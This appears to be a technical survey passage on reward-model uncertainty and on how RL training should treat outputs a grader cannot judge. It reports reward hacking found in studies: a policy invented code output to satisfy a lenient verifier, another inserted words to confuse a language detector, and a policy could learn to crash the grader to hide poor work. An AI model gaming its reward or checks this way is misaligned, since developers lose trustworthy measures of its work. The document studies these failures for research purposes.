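A Bayesian last layer needs only one model. The language model turns an output into a list of features z, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, θᵀz. The method estimates a distribution over the weights θ instead of a single value. In the version that *RewardUQ* uses, the uncertainty is

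u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected outputs in each training comparison, and λ sets the strength of the prior. Suppose there are just two features and λ is 1. In 100 comparisons, the outputs differed by 1 in the first feature and never differed in the second. An output that has only the first feature then gets an uncertainty of 0.1, while an output that has only the second gets 1.0.

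This formula separates ignorance from rater disagreement quite well. H depends on which outputs people compared, not on which they preferred, so 100 divided votes reduce the uncertainty as much as 100 unanimous ones. However, the method can flag an output as unfamiliar only if the language model gives it unfamiliar features.

Yang and colleagues extended the Bayesian approach to adapter weights throughout the model. They tested it with best-of-n selection on 1,000 prompts, sampling 12,500 outputs for each. A small reward model chose the outputs, and the larger model that had labelled its training data judged the results. With the ordinary scores, quality eventually fell as n grew. Penalties based on the standard deviation or the variance improved the results considerably, and the two worked about equally well.

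*RewardUQ* converts each method's uncertainty into a lower and an upper bound on the reward, by subtracting and adding a multiple of u. For two outputs a and b, these give bounds on the probability that a rater prefers a:

lower P = σ(lower r(a) − upper r(b))

upper P = σ(upper r(a) − lower r(b))

Suppose two outputs each have a score of 0. If each score is bounded by −0.1 and 0.1, the probability that a rater prefers the first output lies between 0.45 and 0.55. If the bounds are −2 and 2, it lies between 0.02 and 0.98. An ordinary reward model would report 0.5 in both cases. The bounds distinguish ignorance from an even split, but they don't show whether the raters are indifferent or sharply divided. *RewardUQ* assumes that raters vary only through the random choice between two outputs, and so treats any uncertainty about the reward itself as ignorance.

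*RewardUQ* compared four methods, training on three preference datasets and testing on the benchmark RewardBench. It scored methods higher for being confident when right and not when wrong. A method counted as confident if its bounds on the two outputs' scores didn't overlap. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings but fell behind the 20 small networks on one dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that kept the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained to judge preferences. *RewardUQ* did not test whether the bounds lead to better selection or training.

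### Reward models that output a distribution

Another approach is to predict a distribution of ratings, as Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) do in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*. Their model, URM, outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of several qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. They interpret the standard deviation as variation in human preferences, and measure ignorance by the largest gap between the scores of three such models.

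The two measures overlap. When Lou and colleagues used arithmetic problems as a stand-in for unfamiliar material, both the gap between models and the standard deviations each model output rose. Training on ratings does not determine what standard deviation a model should output for material it has never seen, so a large one may mean either that raters disagree or that the model is ignorant.

Lou and colleagues discard or penalise outputs with high uncertainty of either kind. This may keep bad scores out of training, but it also removes outputs that the model understands well and people disagree about, and more data would not bring those outputs back.

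In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) predict a series of quantiles, the values below which given shares of ratings should fall. They then adjust the resulting intervals on held-out data so that at least 90% of ratings fall inside. A wide interval means the rating is hard to predict, which again could be because raters disagree or because the model is ignorant. The 90% guarantee applies only to outputs like those in the held-out data, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may become less reliable as training changes the policy.

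The intervals did identify which predictions to trust. On the half of the UltraFeedback dataset where the model was most confident, the mean squared error was 0.383, compared with 0.403 for the best competing method and 1.481 for an ordinary reward model on a random half. The abstract also claims a reduction in reward hacking, but the experiments only test how well the model predicts existing ratings and don't train a policy.

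*RewardUQ* surveys ensembles, Bayesian methods, predicted distributions and the gap between two scores, and mentions no reward model that outputs a credal set or a belief function. Its own bounds come closest, since they amount to lower and upper probabilities of a preference. But their width depends on a multiplier the developer chooses, and they include no separate weight for "undetermined". A developer could also keep an ensemble's individual predictions as a rough credal set, as Manchingal and colleagues do for language models answering questions.

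### Caution, or curiosity in reverse

*From Curiosity to Caution* measures unfamiliarity without training several reward models. Earlier research on exploration gave an agent a bonus for reaching situations where a small network predicted poorly, because poor predictions suggested that the situation was new. The paper's method, caution, instead subtracts a penalty for the same kind of error.

A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical policy outputs. At selection time, each output's score drops by an amount proportional to the squared error of this prediction. Training the second network requires only prompts and sampled outputs, not human ratings.

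The researchers sampled up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. They trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then compared selecting answers by the reward model alone, by the penalty alone and by both combined. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and then at n = 512.

| Test | Reward model | Penalty alone | Both |
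|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

The penalty clearly limited the damage from a large n. On GSM8K, combining it with the reward model's score worked best. Accuracy still fell 1.5 points from its peak, though, while the paper's text describes a steady rise. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model's score and picking the most typical answer worked best. The penalty succeeded there partly because typical answers were more often right, which need not be true of other policies or problems. It would not help with a problem that the policy usually gets wrong and occasionally solves in an unusual way.

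In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer to a problem about laundry first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The researchers think the answer looked unfamiliar because it lacked the required format for the final number. If so, a correct answer without that format might have fallen just as far.

The second network also learns from the policy's outputs instead of the reward model's training data. It can therefore treat an output as unfamiliar even if people have rated many like it, or treat one that nobody has rated as familiar because the policy often produces it.

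At n = 512, the best accuracy was 81.0% when the second network predicted the reward model's features and 74.9% when it predicted those of a random network. Larger versions of the second network had about half the prediction error of the small ones but selected fewer correct answers, apparently because they also predicted the features of unusual outputs well.

### Discarding the score or leaving the policy alone

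Training results also suggest that a penalty for uncertainty can be too strict. Lou and colleagues trained a policy with URM and penalised any output whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. Without the penalty, the trained policy beat the original one in 60.2% of comparisons. Thresholds of 10, 30 and 50 all raised this win rate, and 50, the most lenient, raised it most. The researchers say the stricter thresholds left too few outputs to learn from.

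They also used URM to rank pairs of outputs for another training method. Training on all the pairs could leave the policy worse than it started, but when trained on only the half with the lowest uncertainty, it did better than a policy trained with a reward model that closely matched URM.

Penalising an unfamiliar output trains the policy to avoid it, whereas discarding a pair that contains the output provides no training signal about it. Banerjee and colleagues aim for a similar effect by limiting how far training can move the policy. They multiply the squared change in each output's probability by the variance of its score, and limit the total across outputs. The policy can therefore move freely on outputs whose scores are certain, but has to stay close to its starting point on those whose scores are uncertain.

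In practice they used a related method. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, 80 times with the method and 80 times without it. Ten reward models provided the scores and variances, and a larger reward model judged the results. With the method, 5% of the policies ended up worse than the original model, compared with 29% without it, while the average reward did not differ significantly. Their other tests are less relevant to ignorance, because in those they asked language models to give a wider range of scores to texts that people would disagree about.

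Pan and colleagues propose to reduce the training update for outputs with uncertain scores. In their example, a user asks for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8, but a long, repetitive one scores 20 and raises the group's average to 9, so training would discourage the good answer for being below average. Their method reduces the weight of the long answer almost to zero, but it still calculates the average from all the scores, so training still discourages the good answer. Reducing the weight of an output with an unreliable score is therefore not enough if that score still counts toward the average used to judge the others.

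### Why agreement is not proof of knowledge

An ensemble can detect ignorance only where its members disagree. In 2023, Coste and colleagues found that ensembles reduced the damage from over-optimising a reward, whether they used the average score, the lowest score or a penalty for disagreement. The same year, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles helped but did not solve the problem, because policies could still exploit mistakes that all the members shared.

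Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain this mathematically. Suppose each of J judges makes an error with two independent parts, a shared part c and an individual part u. Then

variance of the average judge's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = [(J − 1) / J] × Var(u)

Here "average judge" means the average of the judges' scores. Adding judges reduces the individual part of the error and leaves the shared part unchanged. Disagreement measures only the individual part, so it gives no information about the errors that remain after averaging.

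In the example with eight unfamiliar outputs, if half the variance of each judge's error is shared, the winner's score averages 1.42 with one judge, 1.13 with four and 1.01 with an unlimited number, though its true value is 0. If the entire error is shared, the judges agree perfectly, so a penalty for disagreement subtracts nothing and the winner's score averages 1.42 however many judges there are.

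More elaborate statistics can't solve this if they use only the judges' scores. Suppose every judge gives an output 0.9. Its true quality may be 0.9, or it may be 0.2 with a shared error of 0.7, perhaps because all the judges learned to favour long answers. Afrin and Shihab prove the general result by showing that adding any amount to an output's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence or an assumption about how the judges err.

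To estimate how much independent information a group provides, they use

effective number of judges = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. In their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be higher, because Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against another AI judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like an error shared by all the others.

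They also had five judges choose among 32 answers to each GSM8K problem. A very small language model wrote the answers, and about 37% of the 120 test problems had at least one correct answer. The answer with the highest average score across all five judges was correct on 10.0% of the problems. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement raised this to 10.8%, a difference of one problem. Compared with using the judges individually, averaging all five raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points and made the winning scores less inflated. But even with the penalty, the ensemble chose a wrong answer on most of the problems that had a correct one.

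Agreement is better evidence when judges have different sources of error. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models worked better when their members already differed before reward-model training than when they differed only because of that training. A program that checks the final answer, or a person who works through the problem, can expose an error that all the AI judges share.

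Such checks may need a lot of data, however. Afrin and Shihab derived a statistical guarantee on how much a winning score could overstate quality, using exact answers as outside evidence. With 80 pairs of answers, the guarantee was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000.

Open-ended questions may have no reliable outside check. Afrin and Shihab compared two further AI judges from different model families and found that their rankings correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A developer who checked a unanimous panel against one of these judges could reach the opposite conclusion with the other.

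## What does scoring "unknown" as zero do to the training gradient?

GRPO compares each rollout's score with its group's average, so the score a developer gives to a rollout that nobody could judge also affects the updates for the other rollouts in the group.

### One group, four treatments

Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a programming task. Two pass the tests and earn 1, two fail and earn 0, and the test machine crashes on the other four, so their verdicts are unknown. The developer could score the unknowns as zero, or remove them before calculating the group's mean and standard deviation. The developer could also score them as zero, calculate all the advantages, and then mask the unknowns, or give them 0.5, the average reward of the graded attempts.

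| Treatment of unknowns | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure | Advantage of an unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score as zero | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Remove, then normalise | +1.00 | −1.00 | No update |
| Normalise, then mask | +1.73 | −0.58 | No update |
| Give the graded average | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |

Removing the unknowns and giving them the graded average both leave passes and failures in balance, and differ only in scale.

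When masking comes after normalising, the four remaining advantages add up to +2.31 instead of zero, because the masked attempts still lowered the average. In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the blogger kalomaze criticises DAPO for masking in this order. In the notes *Skywork Open Reasoner 1*, newfacade describes a team that tried both orders and ended up masking nothing.

An advantage of 0 means only that the reward for that attempt adds nothing to the gradient. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that many training objectives also penalize drift from the original model, and this penalty can still change the policy.

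The treatments differ even more if the four graded attempts all pass. Removing the unknowns produces no update, because the passes all have the same score. Scoring the unknowns as zero gives each pass an advantage of +1 and each crash −1, so the policy learns from this group only to avoid whatever the crashed attempts had in common.

### What each treatment optimises

The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the policy raises some quantity fastest. The quantity each treatment raises is easier to identify without the division by the standard deviation. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) proves that without this division, the average update from K rollouts is (1 − 1/K) times the true gradient of the expected reward, or seven-eighths of it for a group of eight. With the division, the proof fails because the divisor depends on every reward in the group.

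Let r be 1 if an output is good and 0 if it is bad, and let g be 1 if the grader can judge it and 0 if it can't. Let G = E[g] be the share of outputs that the grader can judge, and let m = E[r | g] be the success rate among those outputs. Scoring unknowns as zero records r × g for every output, so training follows the gradient of

E[rg] = m × G

The policy can raise this product by succeeding more often when the grader can judge it, or by producing more outputs that the grader can judge. The product rule separates the two:

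∇E[rg] = G∇m + m∇G

Removal keeps only the first part. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, derive this for answers cut off at a length limit. If training leaves these answers out of both the policy's update and the baseline, it follows

∇E[r | g] = E[(r − m) ∇log π(y) | g]

where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives output y, and ∇log π(y) is the direction that makes y more likely. The right-hand side is the average update under removal, up to scale. It rewards the policy for being right when it finishes and does not directly encourage it to finish. Giving unknowns the graded average has the same effect, because graded outputs get r − m and unknowns get 0.

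In the example, before division by the standard deviation, scoring unknowns as zero gives 0.75 to a pass and −0.25 to a failure or an unknown. Removing the unknowns gives 0.5 to a pass, −0.5 to a failure and nothing to an unknown. Scoring unknowns as zero therefore adds 0.25 to every graded attempt and subtracts 0.25 from every unknown, whatever its quality.

Masking after normalising falls in between. Its baseline is mG instead of m, which gives

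G∇m + m(1 − G)∇G

Masking unknowns but still counting them as zeros in the baseline favours outputs that the grader can judge, though in the example only half as strongly as scoring unknowns as zero. This pressure fades as unknowns become rare. Kalomaze's claim that masking puts no pressure on the policy to avoid what the developer masks is true only if the masked attempts are also removed from the baseline. Zhou and colleagues keep unfinished answers in the baseline to preserve the pressure against them.

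### When the policy can affect what is gradable

If crashes happen at random, the policy can't change G, so ∇G is zero and the gradients under all four treatments point in the same direction as the gradient of E[r], the true success rate. Scoring unknowns as zero still weakens the signal. If half of the crashed attempts were good, a good attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 when the machine works and −0.58 when it crashes, for an average of +0.58. A bad attempt always gets −0.58. With a reliable machine, the advantages would be +1 and −1.

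Scoring unknowns as zero and removing them can push the policy in opposite directions when its output affects whether the grader can judge it. Suppose the policy can give short answers, which the grader can always judge and which are right 60% of the time, or long answers, which the grader can judge only half the time. Of the long answers it can judge, 90% are right. If unknowns score zero, long answers average 0.45 and short ones 0.6, so training moves the policy towards short answers. If unknowns are removed, long answers average 0.9, so training moves it towards long ones.

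Whether it is better to score the unknowns as zero or remove them depends on why the other long answers got no verdict. If they overloaded the test machine but were as good as the rest, long answers are right 90% of the time, and zeros wrongly push the policy away from them. If the policy ran out of space before finishing them, long answers are right only 45% of the time, and removal wrongly pushes the policy toward them. The recorded verdicts are the same in both cases.

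Removing unknowns from the update can even make them more common. Suppose 10% of a policy's outputs pass, 40% fail and 50% are unknown. In a simple model where training adjusts a separate weight for each kind of output, removal multiplies the weight of passes by some factor, divides the weight of failures by the same factor, and leaves the weight of unknowns unchanged. With a factor of 1.65, the weights become 0.165, 0.242 and 0.5, and the share of unknowns rises to 55% because failures lose more weight than passes gain. The share keeps rising until passes outnumber failures, which may never happen on hard problems. In a training run by Zhou and colleagues that left unfinished answers out of both the update and the baseline, almost every answer eventually went unfinished.

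### The score that would be right

The correct score for an unknown output is the probability that it is good, given everything about the output and that the grader could not judge it. If every unknown gets this score, each output's average reward equals its true probability of being good, and training follows the gradient of E[r]. Zero is the correct score only if all the unknowns are bad.

The graded average is the correct score for unknown outputs only if they succeed as often as graded ones. If 90% of the crashed attempts in the example would have passed, the developer should score them 0.9. The group's average would be 0.7, and each unknown would get an advantage of +0.2 before division. If only 10% would have passed, the average would be 0.3 and each unknown would get −0.2.

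Even an accurate average score for all the unknowns, which encourages or discourages ungradable outputs by the right amount, can't teach the policy which of them are better. The average also goes out of date if the policy learns to crash the machine so that poor work can't be graded, because the true success rate of the unknowns then falls.

### Unknowns as verifier errors

Scoring a good but unjudged output as zero has the same effect as a false negative, a good output that the verifier rejects. Giving a bad one full marks has the same effect as a false positive. This makes research on unreliable verifiers relevant. Let ρ⁺ be the false positive rate, the share of bad outputs that the verifier accepts, and let ρ⁻ be the false negative rate, the share of good outputs that it rejects. If errors are otherwise random, the average recorded reward for an output with true reward r is

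ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × r

Subtracting the group's average removes the constant ρ⁺. What remains is the true signal multiplied by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

If crashes randomly turn half of all verdicts into zeros, ρ⁺ is 0 and ρ⁻ is 0.5, so J is 0.5. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that after division by the standard deviation σ, the average advantages of good and bad outputs differ by J/σ. Here that is 0.5/0.43, or about 1.15, which matches the gap between the averages of +0.58 and −0.58 above.

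Rad and colleagues' model predicts that the policy improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. Their experiments on Python programming matched these predictions. Scoring random crashes as zero leaves J positive unless the machine never works, so according to the model, these crashes would slow training without changing where it ends.

Other research is less reassuring about final performance. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that random errors lower the final success rate when training includes a penalty for drifting from the original model. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that the loss in accuracy persisted even with much more compute. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, attribute much of the disagreement to the drift penalty, since Rad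 and colleagues' prediction of full recovery holds without it.

False positives also do more damage than false negatives at the same J, according to the survey. With J at 0.3, a policy trained mostly on false negatives scored 16.0 and one trained mostly on false positives scored 14.6, compared with 20.8 for a policy trained on correct verdicts. This modestly favors scoring "unknown" as 0 rather than 1 when a developer has to guess.

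### Correcting for random errors

If a developer knows both error rates, a simple correction makes the reward right on average:

corrected reward = (recorded reward − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

El Mansouri and colleagues estimated these rates for several reward models from labelled examples. One model accepted 21.6% of bad answers and rejected 32.4% of good ones, so J was 0.46. The correction sets the reward to 1.70 for a pass and −0.47 for a failure. The average reward is then 0.676 × 1.70 − 0.324 × 0.47 ≈ 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one.

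The correction stretches and shifts every reward in the same way, so dividing by the usual standard deviation cancels it. El Mansouri and colleagues leave out the division or divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without errors. With the version that leaves out the division, accuracy rose by 2.3 to 6.7 percentage points on school mathematics and by 0.1 to 1.5 on programming tasks.

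These gains are hard to interpret. The experiments used the same two error rates for every prompt, so the first version multiplies every advantage by 1/J. That could help by strengthening the reward relative to the penalty for drift, without correcting any individual verdict. With the usual division, the correction should have made no difference, but accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one reward model and rose by 0.8 with another. Chance may therefore produce differences as large as many of the reported gains.

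### Errors that the policy can learn

The formula for J assumes that a verifier has the same error rate on every kind of output. Real verifiers tend to fail in particular circumstances, such as when an answer is in an unusual format. Because these errors are systematic rather than random, a policy can learn to trigger or avoid them.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding errors to a verifier for arithmetic problems. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, almost every correct answer initially scored zero. One model learned to answer in Chinese, while another kept using English but inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, so even false negatives this frequent only delayed learning.

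False positives were more dangerous. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, against 85.6% with a correct verifier. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model learned to write code and invent its output instead of working through the sum. Egashira and colleagues found that the result depended mainly on how often the model already produced answers with the rewarded pattern and whether those answers were usually better or worse than average.

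The overall error rate was a poor predictor of training results. Accepting answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low made training level off. Accepting errors in only one direction produced fewer false positives at the start but worse results.

Scoring unknown verdicts as zero produces systematic false negatives when some good outputs are harder to judge than others. The experiment with English suggests that a policy can often work around them, but the workaround did little harm there because the sums have the same answers in Chinese. A policy can't work around a grader that can't judge a whole subject. As Egashira and colleagues note, if every answer in a subject scores zero, the policy gets no useful signal there.

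### What an audit of four verifiers found

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, shows how systematic such errors can be in ordinary software. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers to mathematics problems in ways that could not change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection was certainly a false negative. Other rewrites made the answers wrong, to expose false positives. Four verifiers produced a total of 307,420 verdicts.

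Acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% on rewrites that a verifier was supposed to handle. Two settings of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of pairs. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures for one of those settings.

Xin also separated rejections from cases in which a verifier returned no verdict. One verifier, which compares tidied text, judged every rewrite and wrongly rejected 4.8%. Another, which uses a symbolic algebra program, accepted every correct rewrite it could judge but returned no verdict on 12.7%. If a developer records a missing verdict as zero, both verifiers seem to sometimes reject correct answers, which hides the fact that the first needs better comparison rules while the second needs to read more kinds of input.

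The missing verdicts were far from random. The algebra-based verifier returned no verdict on any of the 2,062 unreduced fractions or the 634 rewritten sets. Scoring these answers as zero would teach a policy to reduce its fractions, which might be welcome, but also to avoid notation that some answers need. The same verifier accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, because it allowed a relative error of one in ten thousand.

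The audit doesn't show how much these errors would harm training. Real models don't produce all the rewrites equally often, and Xin did not train a policy. A developer therefore can't use the percentages as values of ρ⁻ in the correction formula.

Errors can also cluster within a group. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based verifier's failures across eight attempts at the same problem, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. If all eight attempts score zero, the problem is wasted but does no other harm. Zeros on only some attempts can do more harm because they change how the attempts compare with each other.

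### When a wrong reward is harmless or helpful

An incorrect reward doesn't always slow learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses which outputs gain probability during training. An error on an output that the policy almost never produces has little effect. If a reward is already below the policy's average and the output isn't one of the best, exactly how low the reward is usually doesn't matter either. So when nobody could judge an output and it is in fact poor, scoring it as zero is often harmless.

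A reward that is too low can even help. In one simulation, the best output was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and every other output −1. The policy initially produced the mediocre output more often than the best one, so training first concentrated on the mediocre output and stalled there. When the researchers wrongly scored the mediocre output −1, the policy moved straight to the best one. They prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best output starts out rare enough.

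A similar effect appeared when a language model was trained to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier, giving half marks for following just one could teach the model only the easy instruction, while rewarding only complete success could teach it both. But in some cases half marks worked and rewarding only complete success failed. The proof covers a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients.

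Giving every unknown a fixed score of 0.5 can encourage failed attempts. Suppose one of eight attempts passes, three fail and four are unknown. The group's average is then 0.375, so training encourages the unknowns because they score above it. If they are really failures and more common than passes, the policy may settle on producing them. Scoring unknowns as zero prevents this, but it helps only if the grader can recognise the best outputs. If a policy's best proofs are too long for the checker, they also score zero and training discourages them.

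## Should attempts that cannot be graded be left out of training?

Scoring every ungradable attempt as zero can teach a policy to avoid good work that the grader cannot grade. Several teams have instead left those attempts out of training, with mixed results, partly because they left out different kinds of attempts. A server crash and an answer that runs past the length limit both leave an attempt ungraded, but the policy is usually responsible only for the long answer.

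### The damage from false verdicts

Sandbox failures show why a developer might want to leave attempts that cannot be graded out of training. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* found such failures in about 16% of early rollouts. In the worst cases, one failure left the agent with empty observations for about 40 more steps. After the team repaired the sandbox, the error rate fell below 2% and training collapsed about a tenth as often.

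The team repaired the faults instead of excluding the affected rollouts, so its results don't show how well exclusion works. Exclusion would not have worked for some of the faults anyway, because a developer can only leave out attempts known to be faulty, and a bug that turns a pass into a failure produces a verdict that looks normal.

False zeros also distort evaluation. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train coding agents inside existing harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its context. They evaluated the same starting model four times. The four scores differed by up to 2.4 percentage points when they counted attempts lost to harness failures as zeros, but by no more than 0.8 points when they left those attempts out.

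In another of their runs, tasks were failing during setup, so only 60 of 172 attempts reached the verifier. The average validation reward fell from 0.556 to 0.150, which could have been mistaken for a collapse of the policy. If the other 112 attempts counted as zeros, about 43% of those that reached the verifier passed.

### How a quarantine rule works

*Explore More, Drift Less* describes the most explicit rule for deciding what to exclude. Its agent completes everyday tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of applications, by writing and running Python code. When an episode ends without a verdict, the system handles it as follows:

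1. The server checks whether the fault was its own. Examples include a crashed worker process, a failed infrastructure request, or corrupted data that spread from one episode to another.
2. If the agent caused the problem, the episode scores 0, like any wrong answer. This covers infinite loops, excessive memory use and requests that corrupt only the agent's own episode.
3. If the server caused the problem, the system removes the episode before calculating the group's mean and standard deviation.
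4. The remaining episodes get their advantages as usual.

If one episode uses up the memory and a neighbouring episode crashes as a result, the first scores 0 and the second is left out of training.

Suppose two of eight attempts pass, four fail their tests, one gets stuck in a loop and one crashes because of the server. The rule removes the crash and counts the loop as a failure, so the average score is 2/7. Each pass gets an advantage of +1.58, and each of the five failures gets −0.63. If the crash had been kept with a score of zero, each pass would have got +1.73 and each failure −0.58.

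Before the team stabilised the server, training runs levelled off at around 47% of test tasks completed. Comparable runs afterwards reached 73–74%, a larger gain than the team got from any single training choice they tested (at most 17.4 points).

However, nobody knows how much of the gain came from quarantine. The team also gave each worker a memory limit, isolated episodes from one another and restarted unhealthy workers, so fewer episodes failed in the first place. It did not record how many episodes the rule excluded or retrain with those episodes scored as failures, which *Explore More, Drift Less* acknowledges would have been the natural test. The scores are good evidence that a reliable server helps, but little evidence about how to handle the faults that remain.

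### Two tests of masking

*DAPO* tested masking more directly by excluding answers cut off at the length limit from the training update. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics questions, a model trained with plain GRPO scored 30%. With masking it scored 36%, or about two more questions answered correctly.

Further changes brought the score to 50%, but it isn't clear that masking contributed. According to kalomaze, the documentation for verl, the training software *DAPO* used, states that most of the experiments, including the best one, ran without the mask because it overlapped with a separate penalty for long answers.

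*SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, combines masking with graded penalties. Its policy reads a description of a planning problem, such as scheduling a fleet of vehicles, and writes a program to find the best plan. The grader runs the program and compares the result with a known optimum.

| Outcome | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Correct result | 1 |
| Program runs but gives the wrong number | 0 |
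| No code found, or the constraints cannot all be met | −0.1 |
| Syntax error or unfinished code | −0.15 |
| Solver runs for more than 120 seconds | Excluded |
| Answer reaches the length limit | Excluded |
| Problem is too large or of an unsupported type for the solvers | Excluded |

The system tries a second solver before treating a large problem as ungradable. The main solver's licence limits it to 2,000 variables or constraints, so larger problems go to the second, which accepts up to 20,000. If the second solver returns a number, the attempt gets an ordinary score.

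The team compared three versions on 93 hard problems, with eight attempts at each. With rewards of 0 and 1, 25.5% of attempts were correct. The graded penalties raised this to 34.4%, and masking raised it to 35.9%, a further gain of about 11 correct answers out of 744. The number of problems solved at least once rose from 46 to 48.

A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and most of the improvement came from the penalties. The team also did not test masking with rewards of 0 and 1, which matters because the penalties change the effect of including an ungradable attempt. With penalties, a placeholder score of 0 would rank such an attempt above a syntax error.

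### One timeout, several interpretations

Teams disagree most about attempts that run out of time, turns or tokens. Du and colleagues exclude attempts that fail during setup or exceed a time limit. But if an agent runs out of turns or tokens, the verifier still grades whatever it has produced, and they use that grade in training.

All three harnesses used the same sandbox system, but the share of attempts excluded was 2.4% with OpenHands SDK, 6.4% with OpenCode and 7.1% with Claude Code. The main cause was timeouts with Claude Code and setup failures with OpenCode. Timeouts therefore depend on how the harness and the policy use their time, as well as on the server.

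Excluding timeouts may also remove a reason to work quickly. With OpenHands SDK, the average attempt grew from about 47 to 83 turns during training. Much of the extra work seems to have been useful, since agents reread files more often after editing them and solved more tasks. But excluding timeouts does nothing to discourage an agent from checking its work for so long that it runs out of time.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) treats the deadline as part of the task. The paper describes training teams of one lead agent and up to eight specialists, who share a workspace and a message board. The team earns rewards for progress during the task and keeps them if time runs out. An attempt that reaches the deadline therefore still gets a score, and the policy has an incentive to divide up work and finish sooner.

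This approach only works if partial progress is worth something and the grader can measure it. Half of a software patch may be worthless, and it may be impossible to tell from an unfinished proof whether the rest would have worked.

| System | Limit reached | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| *Explore More, Drift Less*, AppWorld | Agent's own loop reaches the turn or time limit | Score 0 |
| Du and colleagues | Elapsed time | Exclude |
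| Du and colleagues | Turns or tokens | Keep the verifier's verdict |
| *SLAI T-Rex-V2* | Solver time or answer length | Exclude |
| Zarov and colleagues | Elapsed time | Keep the reward earned so far |

Developers can also exclude parts of an attempt. *ClawGym II* arranges the policy's responses within each attempt into a tree. If the server repeats a request, or the harness rejects an invalid response and asks for another, the abandoned response becomes a dead end in the tree, and the system filters it out. Filtering out a response that the server lost is reasonable, but an invalid response is the policy's own mistake, and leaving it out of training misses a chance to discourage such mistakes.

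### Does masking teach the policy to ignore a problem?

Kalomaze objects to masking in general, arguing that users don't discard answers that are too long or repetitive, so training shouldn't either. Masking "is the absence of pressure," kalomaze writes, because the policy learns only from attempts that happened to avoid the problem and gets no direct training signal to avoid it more often.

The post's main example is Open-R1, an open project to reproduce the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its developers masked truncated answers and found that rewards rose while results on separate tests got worse. Kalomaze suspects masking removed too many of the hard problems, which tend to need longer reasoning. The developers attributed the decline to small batches, and kalomaze acknowledges that too many other factors varied to prove masking was responsible.

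*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence because it compares three treatments using the same starting model and settings. The model already tended to reason at length. In a related run, the same limit of about 8,000 tokens initially cut off roughly 40% of answers.

When the researchers removed truncated answers before calculating the group's average, the answers that finished became more accurate. But the share of truncated answers kept rising and overall training accuracy fell. The researchers describe this as apparent reward hacking. We would also expect this result from the gradient when truncated answers are removed.

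With truncated answers scored as zero, the policy quickly learned to finish more often, but the accuracy of its finished answers dropped sharply during roughly the first 100 steps before slowly recovering. Masking the truncated answers after calculating the average gave results in between.

He and colleagues then tested the trained models with a limit of 32,000 tokens, enough for most answers to finish. All three treatments gave the same accuracy, so masking had preserved no more reasoning ability than zeros had. In the related run, which used zeros, the average answer shrank from about 12,500 to 5,400 tokens with little change in accuracy, and later training with higher limits improved accuracy further.

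These results don't necessarily contradict *DAPO*. He and colleagues started with a model that wrote far more than it needed to, so pressure to be brief did little lasting harm. *DAPO* started with a base model that had not yet learned to reason at length, and let it write up to about 20,000 tokens. A penalty for length may do more harm when a model still needs to learn to use a long answer.

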